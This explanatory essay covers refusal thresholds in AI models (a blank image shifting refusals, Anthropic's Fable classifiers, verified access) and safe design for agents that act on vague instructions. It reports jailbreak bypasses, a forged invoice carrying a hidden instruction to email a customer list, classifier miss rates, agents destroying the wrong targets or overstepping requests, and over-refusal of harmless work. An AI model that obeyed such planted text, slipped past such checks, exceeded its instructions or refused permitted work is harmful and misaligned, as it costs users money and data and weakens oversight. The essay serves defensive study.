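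Something unrelated to the request can also move a model's refusal threshold. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests, none of which mentioned an image. They tested 17 open models that accept text and images, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total.

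The blank image clearly changed c in 17 of the settings, making the model stricter in ten and more lenient in seven. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40 per cent of harmless requests without the image and 74.1 per cent with it. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, adding the image reduced refusals of harmful requests from 61.8 to 29.3 per cent and of harmless requests from 20.9 to 4.8 per cent. Its d′ stayed at about 1.1, so the image made the model more lenient without affecting how well it told the two kinds of request apart.

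Harmless and harmful requests moved in the same direction in all 14 settings where both clearly changed. Ordinary photographs had about the same effect as the blank image, but filler text of the same length usually did not.

In most settings the image came after the request, so it couldn't have affected how the model processed the request's words. The image seems to affect the final decision to answer or refuse. In one model, the researchers measured the average change the image made to the model's internal state, then added that change to the model's state as it processed 100 harmless requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65.

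An attacker can try a request with and without a picture and use whichever version works. A user who accidentally leaves a holiday photo attached may get a refusal without knowing why. Zhang and colleagues tested only open models without separate classifiers, so commercial products may behave differently. Still, a developer who tests refusals with text alone could miss a large change in how often a model refuses harmless requests and answers harmful ones.

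### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers to protect its Claude Fable models. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the model's skills in areas such as cybersecurity could do serious damage without safeguards. The classifiers check the user's requests and the model's output. They also check the files, search results and stored memories that the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

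Reading the whole exchange can expose an attack split into innocent-looking steps, but it can also make a model block a harmless request because of a file the user did not write.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. Because the threshold is strict, an attacker who gets slightly past it may reach only low-risk help. Anthropic considers a bypass found by Amazon researchers to be an example. The researchers persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same.

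The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It has since proposed rating bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone can use them and how easily others can find them. A developer could use such ratings to treat some false acceptances as more serious than others.

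Before the launch of Fable 5, testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before attackers use them on a large scale.

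At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it, which reduced biology blocks by about 85 per cent in testing. A more lenient threshold could also produce such a drop. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and ambiguous research requests, which suggests that it separates harmful from harmless requests better (a higher d′), but it gave no figure for how many of those requests the classifier misses.

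Published figures for false rejections in everyday use are also limited. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Some of those sessions presumably involved harmful requests, so the share with only false rejections was lower. Rates also varied widely between users. A novelist might never have been blocked, while a biologist might have been blocked on almost every question. Jordan's figure of 8.7 per cent directly measures false rejections, but only for Opus 5 and requests that sound risky.

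Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model replies, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It limits these charges to categories, such as biology, where it says false rejections are least common. The charges make probing the classifiers more expensive for attackers, but a biologist whose harmless question is blocked has to pay too.

### Partial help and weaker models

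A model can often help with part of a request. If someone asks for a convincing phishing email to use in staff training, the model could explain the warning signs without writing a message that is ready to send.

Jordan's results suggest that models could answer many refused requests with an explanation instead. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and had a model rewrite them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models that had refused the originals consistently answered 263 of the rewritten versions. The requests came from the harmless and controversial test sets, so the result does not show that models would explain any topic. Jordan also notes that the experiment needs a control in which the wording changes but the user still asks for the same thing.

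Telling a model to offer partial help has only a modest effect. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, safe help made up 6.8 per cent of responses when the system prompt asked for it and 2.8 per cent with other prompts.

When Fable's classifiers block a request, they usually pass it to a weaker model, which answers if its own safeguards allow. This makes false rejections less disruptive. Opus 5 currently takes over for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice that the model has changed. Neither model answers requests that try to extract hidden reasoning.

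A designer can accept more false rejections if each one does less harm. Suppose a classifier has a d′ of 2.3, and the threshold that minimises expected harm blocks 72 per cent of harmful requests and 4.4 per cent of harmless ones. If the system sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, and this does a tenth as much harm to a harmless user, the best threshold becomes stricter by ln(10)/2.3, or about one standard deviation. The classifier then catches 94 per cent of harmful requests and reroutes 24 per cent of harmless ones. More harmless requests are affected, but the total loss to harmless users falls by almost half. This assumes that the weaker model can't do serious harm with the requests it receives.

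Users need to know when this has happened, or they may mistake a weaker answer for the best one available. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards. It reasoned that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and reject very few harmless requests. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) published a statement in which the company called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to show users every switch.

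Rerouting can also make a model hard to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

A system could also send uncertain cases to a person. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported its highest level of confidence in 85 per cent of cases and was right in 98.3 per cent of those. Gondil suggests that people review the rest. This would work less well for GPT-5.2, which made 80 per cent of its errors at the highest level of confidence. The models were also predicting whether they would refuse, not whether they should, so a question that a model confidently refuses, such as the one about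 the Python process, would never be sent for review.

### Verified access for professionals

When a programmer and a thief type the same words, evidence about who they are can help tell them apart. Anthropic gives approved cybersecurity organisations access to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Security researchers whose defensive work triggers blocks on Opus can apply to a Cyber Verification Program. A Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards.

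Verification makes attackers rarer among the people who receive access. Suppose it admits half of the legitimate professionals and 1 per cent of the attackers. The ratio of attackers to professionals falls by a factor of 50. For a classifier with a d′ of 2.3, the best threshold therefore becomes more lenient by ln(50)/2.3, or 1.7 standard deviations. The classifier that rerouted 24 per cent of harmless requests would reroute fewer than 1 per cent.

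But that classifier would catch only 46 per cent of harmful requests from verified users, instead of 94 per cent. This is a serious problem if an attacker steals a verified account or an approved researcher turns dishonest. A developer can limit the damage by lifting only the safeguards that would block each person's work. Anthropic's planned biology programme, for example, was to remove Fable 5's biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those for cybersecurity.

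Verified access also treats people unequally. In the example, half of the legitimate professionals fail verification and still face the strict classifier. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objects that access is determined by "who you are, not by what the model can do". A large company can prove its identity and purpose more easily than a self-employed security researcher.

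Eligibility rules can widen this gap. Anthropic has a separate plan for scientists. The applicant must be a principal investigator, or equivalent, at an academic or nonprofit institution, and can then add other lab members. The plan doesn't lift the biology safeguards, but a similar rule for restricted capabilities would shut out independent researchers and anyone whose supervisor did not apply.

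A rule that excludes some users based on identity can shut out everyone if the provider can't check who its users are. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

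A developer can monitor a request instead of simply allowing or blocking it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks. To find attacks that span many requests, the company keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it logs every time staff look at the data, does not train new models on it and deletes almost all of it after 30 days.

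Those promises have not satisfied everyone. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns that safety monitoring and potential government visibility are now "adjacent concepts". Some of the independent testers withheld their own prompts because of the retention rule. The rule applies to every customer, so even a law firm that never triggers a classifier must let Anthropic store its clients' confidential documents for a month or use a different model.

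## How agents can handle vague instructions safely

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells her agent to "deal with the invoices in my inbox", and a thief has forged one of the twelve. She has not read them, but her request gives them authority because she wants the agent to act on the amounts and due dates, which appear only in the invoices. A model trained to rank instructions by source will give all twelve the lowest priority, so it cannot use that ranking to decide which ones to pay.

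The thief might hide an instruction in the forged invoice for AI assistants to email him the firm's customer list. He might copy a real supplier's $8,000 invoice and change only the account number. Or he might bill the firm $180 for a directory listing it never ordered. Only the first is a prompt injection. In the other two cases, the agent can lose the firm's money by handling the invoice as it would a genuine one.

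The agent can infer that the user wants every bill paid and pay them all, ask her what she meant, act within limits (for example, by preparing payments for her to release), or decline. Paying them all would include the forged one, and declining would leave eleven genuine bills unpaid.

### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that the agent's intended action is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the share of wrong actions that a question would prevent, and K the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask when:

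p × r × L > K

Suppose 1 per cent of invoices are forged, the owner spots 90 per cent of the forgeries she is asked about, and each interruption costs $2 of her time. For a $60 phone bill, asking saves 0.01 × 0.9 × $60 = $0.54 on average, so the agent should pay without asking. For an $8,000 invoice, asking saves $72, so the agent should ask. Asking is worthwhile for payments above about $222.

Whether the agent should ask before paying also depends on evidence about the particular invoice. If the account number on the phone bill differs from last month's, the chance of forgery might be 30 per cent, and asking would be worth $16. A thief who knows the break-even point can send a series of $200 invoices, so the agent needs a limit on the total it pays without asking.

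Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, trace this kind of reasoning back to work by Horvitz in 1999. Their own model lets an agent search for the missing information, or do other work while it waits for an answer. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a supplier's account number is in the firm's payment records, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 40 per cent chance of success, but after three failures the next has only a 17 per cent chance, and asking may become the better choice. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, since it can do that work until the owner answers.

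The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, but an agent that searched the inbox instead of the payment records might find an account number that the thief had sent in an earlier email.

A question can also come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. That mistake wastes time, but a question about an account number is useless once the agent has sent the money.

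### Whether agents notice what is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 500 reports of real software problems, which a model had shortened until important details were missing. Another model played the user and used the full report to answer the agents' questions. Every agent solved more problems when it had to ask questions than when it worked from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent.

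Without an explicit prompt, the agents almost never asked questions. In a second test, each agent received either the full or the short report and could choose whether to ask. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Sonnet 4 failed to ask for 44 per cent of the short reports and asked needlessly for 8 per cent of the full ones. A prompt that described questions as critical to success cut those figures to 18 and 3 per cent, which raises d′ from about 1.6 to 2.8. With the same prompt, Llama asked questions for 94 per cent of the short reports and 93 per cent of the full ones, so whether it asked had almost no relation to whether information was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

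The agents also differed in what they asked. Sonnet 4 explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions, mostly about things it could not find out itself. Llama asked fewer and vaguer questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. For the invoices, "This supplier's account number has changed since March. Did they tell you?" is a better question than "Shall I pay these?" because it gives the owner something to check. The simulated user may have been more cooperative than a busy person would be, and much stronger models have since appeared.

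In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on requests where a wrong guess could destroy something, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 requests, from exact to vague, and turned off confirmation prompts. When the agents acted on requests that named the exact target, they did the right thing and nothing more 68 per cent of the time. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 9 per cent, and the agents acted on the wrong object 75 per cent of the time.

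By the rule above, an agent should ask more readily as the possible loss grows, but the size of the loss barely changed what these agents did. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would have been contained, and in 64 per cent when it would have been irreversible and affected other people. The choice of model and of harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) mattered much more. DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in only 1.7 per cent of runs. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent with OpenAI's own harness and 10.5 per cent with another, perhaps because OpenAI's makes asking easier.

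A missing rule is harder to notice than a missing target. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 tasks and tested 20 combinations of model and harness. The table gives the average results when a part was missing. The last column estimates the success rate if somebody had answered the agents' questions.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, with questions answered |
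|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

The zero is partly a result of the test's design, which held agents to rules that nobody had told them. But the agents could have asked what was allowed, and they seldom did. For example, the owner of the invoices might require someone to phone a supplier before paying into a new account. An agent that doesn't know this rule will clear the inbox without the call, and the job will look finished to the owner.

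Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. In tests of the method in *CLEAT* (2026), the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases.

### Why people stop reading permission prompts

A developer could avoid relying on the agent's judgement by making it ask before every action that changes something. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked roughly this way, prompting users before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of the prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent.

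Most of the commands were harmless, so approving nearly all of them was not in itself careless. To see what people would catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

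If one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, a user has to read for about 11 hours to catch one. So she soon stops checking them, like an email user who sees mostly false warnings.

The testers were not risking their own files, and people may take more care with real work. But Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had switched off at least some prompts, either by bypassing permissions or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

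If fatigue leaves the owner catching 13.6 per cent of the forgeries she is asked about instead of 90 per cent, the break-even payment rises from $222 to about $1,470. Asking about the $8,000 invoice is still worthwhile, but it saves $11 on average instead of $72. A needless question about a phone bill therefore costs more than $2, because it also makes her less likely to read an important one.

People seem to read some requests for approval. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, though they may have been correcting plans they disliked rather than catching dangers. Even so, an agent may well get more attention by showing one list of proposed payments, with unfamiliar accounts at the top, than by interrupting twelve times.

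### Letting a classifier approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check. It is now the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without approval. For riskier actions, a fast classifier flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions.

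In Anthropic's early tests, the fast classifier alone blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. Adding the slower classifier reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4 per cent but raised the miss rate to 17 per cent. The pair is more lenient than the fast classifier alone, but it also distinguishes overstepping from ordinary actions better, with a d′ of about 3.6 instead of 2.9. The tests included only 52 overstepping actions, so the pair's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

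Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, far more than the testers did. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

The classifiers receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. A planted instruction therefore can't influence them directly, but they also can't determine where a detail came from. A similar check on the invoice agent would probably block an email that sent the customer list to a stranger, because nothing in the owner's request calls for it. But a payment to a supplier would look like what she asked for, even if the account number came from the thief.

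In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated a vague remark as permission. A user who asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. "Deal with the invoices" could just as easily be taken to permit more than the user intended.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, and many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier. The test used an early version, and the scenarios were harder than everyday use, but they are more like the invoice request than an obviously dangerous command is.

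Auto mode did much better against prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the company's latest models with auto mode off, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation.

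### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

A designer can assume that the agent will sometimes be fooled, and limit the damage it can do. Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, means giving a program only the powers its current task needs. The invoice agent has to read the inbox, look up suppliers and make payments, but it doesn't need to email strangers. Without that power, it cannot send the customer list to the thief, however persuasive his hidden instruction. If it can pay only accounts that the owner has already approved, it also cannot send money to the changed account number.

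A sandbox does this for code by confining a program to certain files and network connections. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes how Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, which reduces the number of permission prompts. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. An invoice agent, for example, needs network access to reach the bank. If it is also allowed to send email, the sandbox can't distinguish a proper message from a leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an injected instruction can then get data out in a plausible email.

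Spending caps limit the loss. With caps of $200 per payment and $500 a day, an owner who checks her account once a week can lose at most $3,500 between checks. The $180 directory invoice still gets through. A lower cap would stop it, but would also send more genuine bills back to her.

Another approach is to make actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs a coding agent's command with the network off and lists the effects. A separate model compares those effects with the user's request, and if it objects, Caper restores the snapshot. Checking the effects helps because the same command can do different things in different projects. "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but in a project with a faulty or malicious script it may also delete the source code.

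Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged files, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command. Harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked 1 per cent of the harmless ones. When the approving model could read the whole conversation but not the command's effects, harm rose to 17.6 per cent and the model blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless tasks. None of the attackers tried to detect the sandbox or delay the damage.

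A bank transfer takes effect outside the sandbox, so restoring a snapshot does not bring the money back. The closest equivalent to a snapshot is a one-day hold on the transfer, which helps only if the owner reads a notice such as "$8,000 to an account you have never paid".

### Fixing the plan before reading the invoices

All these measures let the agent read a hostile invoice and then decide what to do next. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare prompt injection to memory corruption, in which an attacker's input alters a running program's memory and can take control of the program. Decades of defences for languages such as C and C++ did not end those attacks. The lasting remedies were to prove the code correct, which is very laborious, or to use a language that rules out such errors. The paper concludes that defenders can't win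 an arms race without a clear boundary between code and data.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts such a boundary around the model instead of trying to train one into it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Applied to the invoices, the steps would be:

1. A privileged model reads the owner's request but none of the invoices. It writes a plan in the form of a short program: find the invoices, extract the supplier and amount from each, look up the supplier's account in the firm's records, and pay.
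2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs information from an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns only the values requested, such as a name and an amount.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

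The hidden instruction to email the customer list now fails because the plan contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. At worst, the quarantined model returns a false name or amount.

The labels are meant to catch false values, but the policy is hard to get right. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example policies forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. That would block payment of every genuine invoice, since the amount always comes from the invoice. A more practical policy would accept an untrusted amount up to a cap but require an account number from the firm's own records. A thief who changed the account number on an invoice would then get nothing, because the money would go to the real supplier. Like a passkey, the lookup removes a judgement that a hurried person could get wrong.

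With CaMeL, the privileged model still has to interpret the vague phrase "deal with" before any invoice has been opened. If its plan is to pay the account listed on each invoice, and no policy forbids this, the interpreter will pay a thief whose account is listed on one.

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension can catch some bad plans before they run. For example, a firm could require a confirmation before any payment to a new account. If some path through the plan skips the confirmation, the checker produces an example of such a path and the model tries to repair the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

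The table shows what each design would do if used alone.

| Design | Hidden instruction to email the customer list | Real supplier's $8,000 invoice with the thief's account | $180 invoice from an invented supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power to send email | Stopped | Paid | Paid |
| Cap of $200 per payment | Sent | Held for the owner | Paid |
| Payments only to approved accounts | Sent | Stopped | Stopped |
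| One-day hold on payments | Sent | Stopped if the owner notices | Stopped if the owner notices |
| CaMeL, account taken from the invoice, no payment policy | Stopped | Paid | Paid |
| CaMeL, account taken from the firm's records | Stopped | Real supplier paid | Held for the owner |

The last design also holds the first invoice from any genuine new supplier. It fails if the thief has already phoned the owner, posing as the supplier, and persuaded her to update the firm's records.

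### What the restrictions cost

People want a general agent partly because they can't foresee every step of a task, but CaMeL needs the steps in advance. If one invoice offers a discount for early payment and another requires the firm to confirm delivery first, a fixed plan may handle neither. Even routine tasks need extra preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add a full description of what each tool returns, because the planning model writes code to process the results before seeing them.

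Estimates of how much designs of this kind reduce task completion vary widely. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a reduction of up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo, a test that includes banking, travel and office tasks. *ActGuard* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks. The undefended agent completed 35 per cent of the tasks under attack and fell for 51 per cent of the attacks. CaMeL also took four times as long per task as the undefended agent, though this test used only one model.

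*CapLite* (2026) compares its design with four others on small language models. In DRIFT, IPIGuard and Progent, a model writes some of the security rules. An undefended agent used 28,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) per task.

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | about 29% | 20 of 13,935 | 93,700 |
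| DRIFT | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| Progent | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |

Among these five designs, those that completed more tasks also let more attacks succeed. But a design's ranking depends on the test. Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make, was the most useful and least secure of the five. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), it was the most secure against one type of attack, but its utility score fell below 0.3. The survey also found that current defences fail systematically against attacks that fit the context and target the agent's reasoning, as a well-forged invoice would.

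Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison unfairly favors undefended agents by letting them take every action without approval, whereas real agents often have to ask before doing anything consequential. They therefore count the approvals each agent would need. On AgentDojo, using security labels to decide when to ask reduced approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, also takes the security rules into account when it plans, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. People quickly stop reading prompts, so asking for fewer approvals could make the remaining requests more effective.

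Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten tasks, she can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is safe only if she sees everything the agent sees. If she vouches for an invoice that contains a hidden line, the agent will trust that line too.

The owner could avoid much of this trouble by adding one sentence: "Pay suppliers we have paid before, to the accounts on file, up to $500 each, and leave the rest for me." Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what an agent may do and what data it may use, since agents rarely ask. A careless user won't write that sentence, but a developer can make those limits the default for payments and let the user relax them later.
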